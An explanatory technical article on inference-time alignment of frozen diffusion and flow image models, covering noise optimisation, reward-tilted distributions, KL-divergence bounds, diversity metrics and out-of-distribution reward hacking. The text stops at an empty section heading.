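# Does Inference-Time Alignment with Frozen Weights Preserve a Model's Quality and Diversity?

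## What is inference-time alignment, and what might it preserve?

Inference-time alignment steers a pretrained generative model towards a reward as it generates, while keeping its weights (the numbers set by training) frozen. The reward is a score for each output, such as an estimate of how much people would like it. Researchers apply the technique to models of images, text and proteins, among other things. The practical motive, according to Liang and Yu (2026) in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, is that retraining a model for every new need is expensive and may be impossible for a user who has no access to the weights.

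Another commonly claimed advantage is that the quality and variety of the model's outputs should survive, because nothing overwrites what it learned in pretraining. How good this argument is depends on what "survive" means and on how the steering works. Most of the evidence concerns text-to-image diffusion and flow models, which turn random noise into pictures.

### From noise to image

Developers train a diffusion model by adding varying amounts of Gaussian noise to real images and teaching a network to remove it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed forward process that turns the data into pure noise through a continuous series of intermediate distributions, and a reverse process that uses the trained network to go back through the same series.

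Flow models offer the simplest version of the mathematics. Jeon and Kim (2026), in *RadAG*, write the mixture of a clean image $z_0$ and a noise vector $\epsilon$ as

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The network sees $z_t$, the time $t$ and the prompt $c$, and learns to predict the difference $\epsilon - z_0$, which serves as a velocity $v_\theta$. Many clean images could lie behind one noisy one, so the best prediction is an average over them. To generate, the sampler draws pure noise at $t=1$ and moves to $t=0$ in small steps:

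$$z_{t'} = z_t + (t'-t)\,v_\theta(z_t,t,c), \qquad t' < t.$$

At any point during generation, $z_t - t\,v_\theta$ estimates the finished image. The estimate is blurry at first and sharpens later. Several steering methods use it to score the image before generation is complete.

Large image models usually run this process on a compressed representation, or latent, which a decoder then expands into pixels. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open model, the latent for a standard image holds 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, so each image starts as a random vector of that size.

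Once the prompt, weights and sampler settings are fixed, the procedure is a function from noise to output. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, write this noise-to-sample map as $M_\theta(z)$, where $z$ is the noise. The same $z$ always gives the same picture, so all the model's randomness comes from the choice of $z$.

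The contents of $z$ depend on the sampler. A deterministic sampler solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE), and its output depends only on the initial noise. A stochastic sampler solves a stochastic differential equation (SDE) and adds fresh noise at every step, so its $z$ includes those draws too. Lai and colleagues show that the exact ODE and SDE have the same distribution at every point in time, although they map a given starting vector to different images. The choice therefore matters little in principle for ordinary sampling, but it matters a good deal for optimisation. Tang and colleagues used 50 stochastic steps, which gave them roughly 50 times as many numbers to adjust (over 800,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5), and the reward rose faster than with the ODE. The extra numbers also give an optimiser more ways to reach noise that no sampler would draw.

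Normal sampling already involves some steering. Most text-to-image systems have used classifier-free guidance, which makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then pushes the step further in the direction of the difference. Jeon and Kim describe this as a tilt towards images that fit the prompt better. The base distribution, meaning the distribution of the pretrained model's outputs for a prompt under normal sampling, therefore already differs from the training data.

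Language models have no comparable noise vector in ordinary use. Their randomness comes from choosing each successive word fragment, so noise optimisation is used for diffusion and flow models, while some other methods also work for language models.

### Rewards, and four ways to raise them

A reward model is usually a network that predicts human judgements. Image research often uses four of them. Aesthetic Score comes from a predictor that estimates, from the picture alone, how highly people would rate its looks. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open image datasets, released the predictor. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward take both the prompt and the picture as input, and their developers trained them on people's preferences among images generated for the same prompt.

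All four are proxies for taste, so the measured reward can rise without the quality it is meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. A common safeguard is to optimise one reward model and track the others as held-out rewards. Tang and colleagues do this, as does *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (Hwang and Sung, 2026). The check is useful but imperfect, because Aesthetic Score, PickScore and HPSv2 all build on CLIP, a network that places images and texts in a common space. A picture that scores misleadingly high on one of them may therefore do so on the others.

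**Fine-tuning** changes the weights. Some methods treat generation as a sequence of decisions and apply reinforcement learning, which needs only reward values. Others, such as DRaFT and AlignProp, differentiate the reward through the whole sampler and adjust the weights to raise the average reward over random noise. Hwang and Sung estimate that fine-tuning takes tens to hundreds of GPU hours and must be repeated for each new reward. Once fine-tuned, the model needs no more compute to generate an image than it did before.

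**Noise optimisation** leaves the weights alone and looks for a better input to the frozen map:

$$\max_z \; r(M_\theta(z)).$$

The program starts from a random draw of the noise $z$, generates an image, scores it, works out how the score would change with each entry of $z$, and adjusts $z$ to raise the score. Where the reward has no usable gradient, the program can try small random perturbations and move towards those that scored well, but this takes much more compute. In a toy experiment in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026), 30 steps with 32 perturbations each required 960 runs of the generator for a single sample. The paper's own method keeps the generator frozen but trains a second network to predict a good correction to the noise in one pass. Much recent work uses one-step or few-step generators, which need little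 compute per attempt.

**Selection** chooses among finished samples. Best-of-N draws N outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It needs no gradients and works with any model that can be sampled, but the compute needed for each answer grows in proportion to N. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes that best-of-N can be very inefficient when the reward is hard to optimise, since it can only choose from what the base model happens to draw.

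**Guidance and resampling** intervene on partly generated samples. Gradient guidance scores the current estimate of the final image, computes which change to the noisy latent would raise that score, and adds the change to the next step. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) runs many partial generations at once, repeatedly copying the promising ones and dropping the rest. *Steepest Guidance* (2026) groups SMC with best-of-N as a form of selection. This makes sense because the base model takes every step in basic SMC, whereas gradient guidance adds a change that was not part of the model's training.

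### The reward-tilted distribution

To discuss how much a method changes, researchers need a measure of distance between distributions. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\log p(x) - \log q(x)\big],$$

measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is also asymmetric, and the order matters here. In alignment, $p$ is the steered distribution and $q$ the base. The divergence is infinite if steering gives positive probability to something that the base model could never produce, yet it charges rather little for leaving things out. A method that kept only a favoured tenth of the base model's outputs, in their old proportions, would be just $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats away.

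The standard objective trades the two off: maximise the average reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the base distribution. Its exact solution is the reward-tilted distribution

$$p^\star(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\lambda\big),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one and $\lambda$ acts as a temperature. The proof is a rearrangement. Substituting the formula into the objective gives

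$$\mathbb{E}_p[r] - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^\star),$$

and the right-hand side is largest when $p = p^\star$. Uehara and colleagues treat most inference-time methods for diffusion models as attempts to sample from this distribution approximately. Plain noise optimisation is an awkward fit, because its objective contains no KL term, and whether the Gaussian starting point does the same work is a matter for the formal case in its favour.

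To see what tilting does, suppose that for the prompt "a cat" the base model draws a tabby 60% of the time, a black cat 30% and a white cat 10%, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2 points, respectively. The last column of the table is the exponential of the entropy, which can be read as the number of equally common kinds of cat that would give the same variety.

| Distribution | Tabby | Black | White | KL from base (nats) | Effective number of kinds |
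|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 | 2.45 |
| Tilted, $\lambda = 1$ | 28% | 38% | 34% | 0.30 | 2.98 |
| Tilted, $\lambda = 0.25$ | 0.2% | 5.2% | 94.6% | 2.02 | 1.24 |

The mild tilt increases variety because the reward happens to favour the rare cat, but the strong tilt nearly eliminates variety. Neither tilt makes any kind of cat impossible, and each picture may be as well drawn as before.

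### Four meanings of "preserved"

People who say inference-time alignment preserves a model may mean that it preserves the weights, the range of possible outputs, the probability of each output, or the quality and variety that a user sees. Freezing the weights guarantees only the first of these.

Keeping the weights frozen is useful because turning off the steering restores the base model exactly, and a reward applied to one prompt doesn't affect any other. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee either of these properties.

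Noise optimisation keeps the final image within the range of the original map, but this constraint may not rule out any output. Lai and colleagues note that, under mild smoothness assumptions, the map defined by the ODE is a smooth one-to-one correspondence of the whole space with itself. Every possible latent, including those that decode to static or nonsense, therefore has a noise vector that produces it. Practical samplers only approximate that ODE, and a few-step generator may not share this property.

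People presumably want to preserve the range of outputs that the model produces from typical noise, meaning noise with the statistics that a random Gaussian draw almost always has. In 16,384 dimensions, for example, nearly every draw has a length close to 128, the square root of the dimension. Even with frozen weights, an optimiser can move away from such vectors. If it does, the result may be an out-of-distribution sample, one that the base model would almost never produce for that prompt.

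Guidance changes the map itself by adding a term to each step. Jeon and Kim's method goes further by perturbing the attention scores inside the network, which determine which parts of an image influence which others. The weights stay the same, but the computation is no longer the one that pretraining produced.

No method can raise the average reward for a prompt while preserving the probability of every output, because those probabilities determine the average. The only open question is how much the probabilities change and for which outputs, and KL divergence is the natural measure of this change.

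Users see whether a picture looks right and whether four pictures for one prompt differ from each other (within-prompt diversity), not a value in nats. Papers disagree on whether inference-time alignment preserves these properties. Kim and colleagues report that their noise corrections raise the reward while largely preserving quality and diversity. *iADD* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method, warns that training-free approaches also lose sample quality as the reward rises. Each claim favors the method its paper proposes, so much depends on how quality and diversity were measured.

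### What the metrics measure and miss

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two large sets of images. It runs both through Inception, an image classifier, fits a Gaussian to each resulting cloud of features, and computes

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big),$$

with $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ the means and covariances. Lower is closer. Ugly images raise the score and so does missing variety, which means that a bad FID does not reveal which of the two went wrong. It needs thousands of images to be stable and is little use on a handful from one prompt. The choice of reference set matters as well. Against photographs, FID is a rough test of realism; against the base model's own outputs, it indicates how far steering has moved the distribution. A steered model could do well on one and badly on the other.

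Like FID, CMMD compares the features of two sets of images, but it uses CLIP features instead of Inception's and measures the distance by maximum mean discrepancy, which does not assume a Gaussian distribution. Its estimate stabilizes with fewer images than FID's. It still combines quality and variety into one number, and because several reward models are also built on CLIP, it is not fully independent of them.

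The Inception Score needs no reference set. It is $\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y))\big)$, where $y$ is the label a classifier assigns to image $x$. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the labels vary across the set. A generator that repeated one perfect picture per category would therefore get the maximum score. For a single prompt such as "a cat", the score is almost meaningless.

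Other metrics measure only variety. The Vendi Score takes a matrix of similarities among $n$ samples, divides it by $n$, and computes the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. The result ranges from 1, when all samples are identical, to $n$, when they have nothing in common. The effective number of cats above is the special case in which two cats are either the same or completely different. The score depends on the similarity measure but not on the quality of the samples, so a varied set of bad samples scores very well.

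LPIPS and DINO distances each compare two images, and averaging either one over pairs of images from the same prompt is a standard measure of within-prompt diversity. LPIPS compares internal features of an image-recognition network, weighted to match human judgements of similarity, and responds strongly to layout and texture. DINO distance uses features from a network trained without labels and tends to track what a picture depicts. Ten pictures of the same cat in different parts of the frame could therefore score as diverse on LPIPS but much less so on DINO. Visual artefacts can inflate both distances, and the average can be the same whether the images are evenly spread or fall into two tight clusters.

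CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, using the similarity of their CLIP features. Tang and colleagues reasonably use it to gauge how far optimised images have strayed from their prompts. *It's Never Too Late* (2026), a study of noise optimisation for diversity, plots CLIP score against DINO diversity and interprets a rise in both as a gain in image quality and diversity. But a higher CLIP score doesn't necessarily mean better image quality. A picture of a waving woman with seven fingers can still match its prompt well, and CLIP is known to be weak on counting and spatial relations.

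Experimenters usually report such scores as averages, and Liang and Yu caution that an average can be good even when rare cases are bad. For example, if steering ruined one image in fifty, the mean CLIP score would hardly change.

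## Why would optimising the noise leave the pretrained distribution intact?

Noise optimisation leaves the noise-to-sample map $M_\theta$ unchanged, so every picture it returns is one the base model could have produced. If the optimised noise vectors, taken together, also stay close to the Gaussian distribution of ordinary noise, the pictures should stay close to the base distribution. The second claim is more useful, and information theory makes it precise.

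### Closeness in the noise implies closeness in the output

Let $p_0$ be the Gaussian distribution of ordinary noise. Let $q$ be the distribution of the noise that a steering method actually feeds to the generator, over many random starts with one prompt. Write $M_\#q$ for the resulting distribution of outputs, so that $M_\#p_0$ is the base distribution. The data-processing inequality states that

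$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M_\#q\,\|\,M_\#p_0) \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_0).$$

The proof takes two lines. Consider the pair $(z,x)$ with $x=M_\theta(z)$. The noise determines the picture, so the divergence between the steered and ordinary distributions of the pair is just $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p_0)$. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the same quantity by picture:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M_\#q\,\|\,M_\#p_0) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim M_\#q}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p_0(z|x)\big).$$

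The last term is never negative, so dropping it gives the inequality. It measures changes in which noise vectors produce a given picture, and these changes are not visible in the picture. If the map from noise to pictures is one-to-one, as it is for the exact ODE, the term is zero and the two divergences are equal.

The inequality also holds for anything computed from the picture, and this puts a limit on how common any kind of picture can become. Suppose the base model produces a broken picture with probability $b$ and the steered model with probability $a$. Then

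$$a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b} \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_0).$$

When $b$ is 1%, a noise divergence of 0.05 nats keeps $a$ below about 5.5%, while 0.5 nats would allow it to reach 22%. These are worst cases, in which all of the divergence goes toward producing broken pictures. Still, the guarantee is strong only when the divergence is small.

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025) use the inequality in *Noise Hypernetworks* to justify working with noise. The standard objective penalises the divergence between two output distributions, which is infeasible to compute for a one-step generator because it requires the density of each picture. The density of Gaussian noise is easy to write down, so a penalty on the noise can stand in for the penalty on the output.

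### The tilted-noise theorem

The same paper contains the best formal result in favour of noise optimisation. It applies the reward tilt to the noise:

$$p_0^\star(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(z)\,\exp\!\big(r(M_\theta(z))/\lambda\big).$$

According to the theorem, passing noise from $p_0^\star$ through the frozen generator gives outputs that follow the reward-tilted distribution $p^\star$ exactly. Among all noise distributions with that property, $p_0^\star$ has the smallest KL divergence from the Gaussian.

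To prove the first part, take any set $A$ of pictures and add up the tilted probability of all noise vectors that lead into it. The exponential factor depends on $z$ only through the picture, so

$$\int_{M_\theta^{-1}(A)} p_0^\star(z)\,dz = \frac{1}{Z}\int_A p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}\,dx,$$

which is the probability of $A$ under $p^\star$. Eyring and colleagues prove the second part with Lagrange multipliers, but it also follows from the chain rule above. Any noise distribution that yields $p^\star$ is at least $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^\star\|p_{\text{base}})$ from the Gaussian, and $p_0^\star$ is exactly that far away, because it leaves the relative frequencies of the noise vectors behind each picture unchanged.

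In the earlier cat example, with $\lambda=1$, the tilt multiplies the density of each noise vector by 3.43 if it leads to a white cat, 1.26 if it leads to a black cat and 0.46 if it leads to a tabby. All white-cat vectors get the same factor, so the white cats keep their poses, backgrounds and lighting in the original proportions. The divergence is 0.30 nats in both the noise and the pictures. Ideal steering therefore changes the relative frequency of two outputs only if their rewards differ.

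The theorem still applies to a stochastic sampler, as long as $z$ includes the noise from every step. Tilting only the initial noise would not be enough, because the later noise draws also affect the reward.

So changing the input distribution of a frozen model can align it as well as the best possible fine-tuning could, in the KL sense. But this result only shows that a suitable input distribution, $p_0^\star$, exists. It doesn't give a way to sample from $p_0^\star$, which has thousands of dimensions and a shape that depends on the whole generator and the reward model.

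### Bounds for learned corrections

Noise Hypernetworks approximates the tilted noise by training a network $f$ that turns each $z$ into $z+f(z)$. If the correction is smooth and invertible, its exact divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_0) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_0}\Big[\tfrac12\|f(z)\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(J) - \log|\det(I+J)|\Big],$$

where the Jacobian $J$ records how each entry of the correction changes with each entry of the noise. The determinant is too expensive to compute at this size, so training keeps only $\tfrac12\|f\|^2$. Eyring and colleagues show that the dropped part is at most $d\,(-\log(1-\kappa)-\kappa)$ in $d$ dimensions, if a change in the noise changes the correction by at most $\kappa<1$ times as much. For small $\kappa$ this is about $d\kappa^2/2$. In 16,384 dimensions, $\kappa=0.1$ gives a worst case of 88 nats, and $\kappa$ has to fall to about 0.01 before the figure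 drops below one nat.

The dropped part matters because it grows as the noise collapses. Suppose $f$ shrinks one coordinate of the noise to a tenth of its value. The exact divergence is 1.81 nats, but the penalty is only 0.41. Shrinking the coordinate to a hundredth raises the divergence to 4.1 nats and the penalty to 0.49. As the coordinate shrinks towards zero, the divergence grows without limit, while the penalty never exceeds half a nat. Different starting vectors then end up with nearly the same value on that coordinate, which is one way to lose diversity. A small penalty is therefore good evidence of preservation only if $\kappa$ is also very small.

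LeNO, the learned method of Kim and colleagues, avoids the determinant by making the correction partly random. It computes

$$a = \eta\,\mu(z,c) + \sigma\epsilon, \qquad z' = \|z\|\,\frac{z+a}{\|z+a\|},$$

where $\mu$ is the learned correction for noise $z$ and prompt $c$, and $\epsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The rescaling gives $z'$ the same length as $z$. The paper proves that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_0) \;\le\; \frac{\eta^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_0}\|\mu(z,c)\|^2.$$

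When $\mu=0$, the random step has no preferred direction and the rescaling restores the length, so $z'$ has exactly the same Gaussian distribution as $z$. The learned correction changes the distribution of the pair $(z,a)$ only by shifting the mean of $a$ by $\eta\mu$. Since the variance stays at $\sigma^2$, the divergence between the pairs with and without the correction is $\eta^2\|\mu\|^2/2\sigma^2$. Both procedures compute $z'$ by applying the same function to the pair, so by the data-processing inequality, the divergence between the distribution of the corrected $z'$ and the original Gaussian is at most this value. The proof does not require the correction to be invertible.

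The tightness of this bound depends on the length of $\mu$, which has as many entries as the noise. The image experiments used $\eta=0.3$ and $\sigma=0.2$, so the bound is 1.125 times the squared length of $\mu$. If a typical entry were 0.1, then in 16,384 dimensions the squared length would be 164 and the bound 184 nats. Training gives the bound a weight of only 0.01 against rewards standardised within each group of trial corrections, so 100 nats count for roughly as much as one standard deviation of reward. The theorem is sound, but for a trained network the bound could be too large to guarantee much. The bound also goes to infinity as $\sigma$ goes to zero, so it does not cover an optimiser that moves each noise vector deterministically.

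### What direct noise optimisation guarantees

Most noise optimisation is deterministic in this way. Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), the method of Tang and colleagues, maximises the reward separately for each image. In its simplest form, one step of gradient ascent with step size $\ell$ is

$$g(z) = z + \ell\,\nabla_z\, r(M_\theta(z)).$$

Let $p_t$ be the distribution of outputs after $t$ such steps from random starts, and let $z_t$ be the noise at that point. Theorem 1 of the paper assumes that the reward is a smooth function of the noise, so that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. It then states that

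$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[r] + \Big(\ell - \frac{\ell^2L}{2}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_z\, r(M_\theta(z_t))\big\|^2.$$

When the step size is below $2/L$, the bracket is positive and the mean reward rises at every step until the gradient vanishes. The proof is standard for gradient methods. Smoothness limits how far the reward can fall below its linear approximation, and averaging this bound over the starting vectors gives the result.

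Tang and colleagues describe this as sampling from an improved distribution, but their theorem guarantees only a higher mean reward. It would still hold if every starting vector led to the same picture. In their toy example, a diffusion model produces points spread evenly over a ring, and the reward has many local maxima. After 100 steps of ascent, the mean reward had risen, but the points had moved towards those maxima and no longer covered the ring evenly.

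The step-size condition is also hard to check for a real image model, since nobody knows $L$. The experiments used Adam, which rescales the step for each entry of the noise, but the theorem covers only plain gradient ascent. Step size matters in practice. In a variant that had to estimate the reward's gradient, a learning rate of 0.01 could make the optimisation of Aesthetic Score diverge, so the team reduced it to 0.001.

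The paper also shows that the improvement stops when the picture reaches a local optimum of the reward, when changes in the noise no longer affect the picture, or when they change it only in directions that leave the reward the same. Its example of the last case is a model whose outputs all lie on a horizontal line, with height as the reward. No choice of noise can raise a point off the line, so the frozen map protects the base distribution completely. Image generators offer much less protection because they have a much wider range of outputs.

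### Reachable outputs and likely outputs

As noted earlier, with the exact ODE, requiring outputs to stay within the map's range excludes nothing, and a Gaussian gives every noise vector positive density. A noise vector 10% longer than usual is a valid input to Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the chance of drawing one at least that long is less than one in $10^{68}$. Keeping the pretrained distribution intact therefore depends on $q$ staying close to $p_0$.

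DNO's basic objective contains no term that keeps the optimised noise close to the Gaussian, and starting from a Gaussian sample does little to replace one. The starting point determines which peak of the reward the ascent reaches, but its other effects fade as the steps accumulate. If the peaks are isolated points in noise space, the distribution of the optimised noise, $q$, ends up on a set with zero volume. Its divergence from the Gaussian is then infinite, so the data-processing inequality gives no finite bound on how far the output distribution diverges from the pretrained one.

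Many methods add a penalty that discourages improbable noise, and Eyring and colleagues write the general objective as $r(M_\theta(z)) - \mathrm{Reg}(z)$. The penalty helps, but maximising this objective is still not the same as sampling. With the natural choice $\mathrm{Reg}(z)=\lambda\|z\|^2/2$, the solution is the point where the tilted noise density is highest, while a sample from that density would usually lie elsewhere. With no reward, that point is the zero vector, which a sampler would almost never draw.

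A one-dimensional example illustrates the difference. Let $z$ be standard Gaussian and let the reward be $-\tfrac12(z-2)^2$, which peaks at 2. Each ascent step of size 0.1 cuts every point's distance to the peak by 10%. The table compares the result with the tilted distribution whose $\lambda$ gives the same mean reward.

| Ascent steps | Mean reward | Standard deviation of $z$, ascent | KL from Gaussian, ascent (nats) | Standard deviation of $z$, tilted | KL from Gaussian, tilted (nats) |
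|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 10 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 1.46 | 0.53 | 1.30 |
| 50 | −0.0001 | 0.005 | 6.75 | 0.012 | 5.96 |

At equal reward, ascent always leaves less variety than the tilt. After five steps it is not far from the optimum, which suggests that stopping early can partly replace a KL penalty. After 50 steps the choice of method hardly matters, because only one value of $z$ gives a nearly maximal reward.

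The loss of spread comes from the curvature of the reward. If the reward were linear in $z$, its gradient would be the same at every starting point, so ascent would move all the points by the same amount, leave their spread unchanged, and produce exactly a tilted distribution. Real rewards do not seem to be linear. Kim and colleagues show, in a linear approximation, that a correction tailored to each noise vector beats a single shared correction by an amount proportional to the variance of the gradient across starting points. When they tried a shared correction for each prompt, the reward rose a little and then levelled off, whereas with tailored corrections it kept rising.

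Maximising each sample separately has a principled defence, but it relies on a different measure of closeness between distributions. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, note that no single distance between distributions is canonical. Using KL divergence leads to the reward-tilted distribution. Using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average cost of moving one distribution onto another, leads to moving each base sample $x$ to the point $y$ that maximises $r(y)-\lambda c(x,y)$, where $c$ is the cost of the move. Basic DNO has no such cost term. Adding one would keep each output near its starting point, but the output could still be implausible, because even a short move can end at a point the base model would never generate.

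### The minimum price of a higher reward

Suppose that someone did build a perfect sampler for the tilted noise. It would still have to change the base distribution, and there is a formula for the least possible change. It starts from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which holds for any function $\phi$ of the output:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_p[\phi] - \log\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\phi}\big].$$

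*A Unifying View of Variational Generative Wasserstein Flows* (2026) proves this from Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm. Rewriting the base average as an average over $p$ gives

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{base}}}\big[e^\phi\big] \;\ge\; \log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\phi-\log(p/p_{\text{base}})}\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_p[\phi] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}),$$

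and rearranging the terms gives the result.

Now let $\bar r$ be the mean reward of the base model and $D$ the gain in mean reward from steering. Choosing $\phi=t(r-\bar r)$ for some $t>0$ gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) \;\ge\; tD - \log\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{t(r-\bar r)}\big].$$

If the reward is Gaussian under the base model with standard deviation $s$, the last term equals $t^2s^2/2$. The right-hand side is then largest at $t=D/s^2$, so

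$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) \;\ge\; \frac{D^2}{2s^2}.$$

Tilting the pretrained distribution with temperature $\lambda$ raises the mean of a Gaussian reward by $s^2/\lambda$. Setting $\lambda=s^2/D$ therefore achieves a gain of $D$ with the smallest possible KL divergence from the pretrained distribution.

The bound also holds outside diffusion models. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017) derives the same inequality for any quantity whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) rearranges it into an upper limit on the gain, $D\le\sqrt{2s^2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, and points out that a better algorithm cannot exceed it. The limit can be higher if the base model produces very high rewards more often than a Gaussian would, because steering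 then has more high-reward samples to favour. For such cases, *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) gives a general version, in which the lower bound on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the largest value over $t$ of the right-hand side before the Gaussian assumption.

Raising the mean reward by half a standard deviation requires a KL divergence of at least an eighth of a nat from the pretrained distribution. A gain of one standard deviation requires at least half a nat, and a gain of three requires at least 4.5 nats. Any increase in mean reward therefore changes the distribution, but a modest increase can require very little change, which is the sound part of the case for noise optimisation.

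The published DNO results allow a rough estimate of how far large gains move the output from the pretrained distribution. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Tang and colleagues raised the average Aesthetic Score from 5.37 to 5.75 with one minute of optimisation per image, to 7.20 with three minutes, and to 8.59 in their longest runs. We can estimate $s$, the standard deviation of the pretrained model's scores, from their best-of-N baseline. It ran for ten minutes at about two seconds an image, which gives about 300 draws, and the best images averaged 6.53. The best of 300 Gaussian draws is on average about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, which puts $s$ near 0.4. The three DNO gains would then require KL divergences of at least 0.5, 10.5 and 32 nats from the pretrained distribution.

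The last figure is about how far the distribution would shift if the base model were restricted to one favoured output in every hundred trillion. It is only a rough estimate, because it assumes a Gaussian shape eight standard deviations from the mean, and a heavier upper tail would lower it. Even so, a gain this large is hard to reconcile with a nearly unchanged distribution.

Steering can increase the divergence from the base model, measured in nats, without reducing quality. For example, the whole change could be toward better lighting, which would please most users. The formula also gives only the minimum divergence, and an inefficient method may far exceed it. The ceiling applies to the measured reward, and what people want may improve by less. Mroueh shows that the ceiling on the true improvement is lower when the reward model overestimates quality, assuming that the overestimate grows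 with distance from the base model.

The usual direction of KL divergence is also lenient about omissions. The reverse direction, from the base distribution to the steered one, becomes large when steering drops things that the base model used to produce. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the sum of the two directions fully determines the best achievable gain. For the reward-tilted distribution, the relation is

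$$D = \lambda\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^\star\|p_{\text{base}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{base}}\|p^\star)\big].$$

For the cats, the two divergences are 0.30 and 0.27 nats at $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=0.25$ they are 2.0 and 3.8 nats, so the divergence due to omissions has become the larger of the two.

Mroueh also gives a lower bound on the reverse divergence, $D^2/(2s_p^2)$, where $s_p$ is the spread of the rewards after steering, again assuming tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. This bound is large when an optimiser pushes every image to nearly the same high score. A gain of $D = 3.2$ points with a remaining spread of 0.2 would mean a reverse divergence of at least 128 nats.

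By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence of the new noise distribution from the original must be at least as large as that of the new output distribution from the original. A method that raises the mean reward therefore cannot leave the noise exactly standard Gaussian, but the change may be hard to see. If the reward were linear in the noise, raising it by eight standard deviations would need only a shift of eight units along one direction. In 16,384 dimensions, that shift changes the typical length of a noise vector from 128 to 128.25, even though the noise distribution is now 32 nats from the original.

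## How can a frozen model be pushed into bad samples?

Tang and colleagues found that unconstrained noise optimisation can push a frozen model to outputs it would not normally produce, although a large divergence doesn't necessarily make the pictures worse.

They separate two kinds of reward hacking. In the first, a flaw in the reward gives ordinary-looking samples scores that are too high. For example, an aesthetic predictor that overrates sunsets would lead the optimiser to sunsets like those the base model already produces. In the second, out-of-distribution reward hacking, the optimised samples fall outside the support of the pretrained distribution, which is the set of outputs it can produce. An image generator's support may include every picture, so their image examples fit only the looser definition of out-of-distribution samples given earlier.

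The two kinds of bad sample need different remedies. Overrated sunsets come from typical noise, so removing them requires a better reward model, and no constraint on the noise will help. Keeping the noise typical may prevent out-of-distribution samples.

### The ring and the duck

The first demonstration uses the toy model from the earlier ring experiment, which generates points between 0.8 and 1.2 from the origin. This time the reward is

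$$r(x) = -(x_1-1.4)^2-(x_2-1.4)^2,$$

which peaks about 1.98 from the origin, well outside the ring. The best point on the ring is near (0.85, 0.85). If the frozen map had confined the outputs to the ring, gradient ascent would have gathered them there. Instead, after 1,000 steps, every sample had left the ring.

These samples exist only because the trained network is imperfect. A perfectly learned, continuous map could not send any noise vector off the ring. If it did, it would also send every vector close enough to that one off the ring, and normal sampling would sometimes draw one of them. A trained network only approximates such a map, and the approximation can be poor for noise unlike its training noise.

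The second demonstration uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "black duck" and rewards brightness, the average value of all pixels. This reward doesn't depend on the prompt, so a brighter duck scores higher whatever its colour. After about 20 steps the duck looked blue, and after 50 it was white. A white duck is an ordinary picture for this model, so it is out of distribution only for the prompt. The example therefore shows a loss of faithfulness to the prompt more than of image quality.

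### Why unusual noise gives bad pictures

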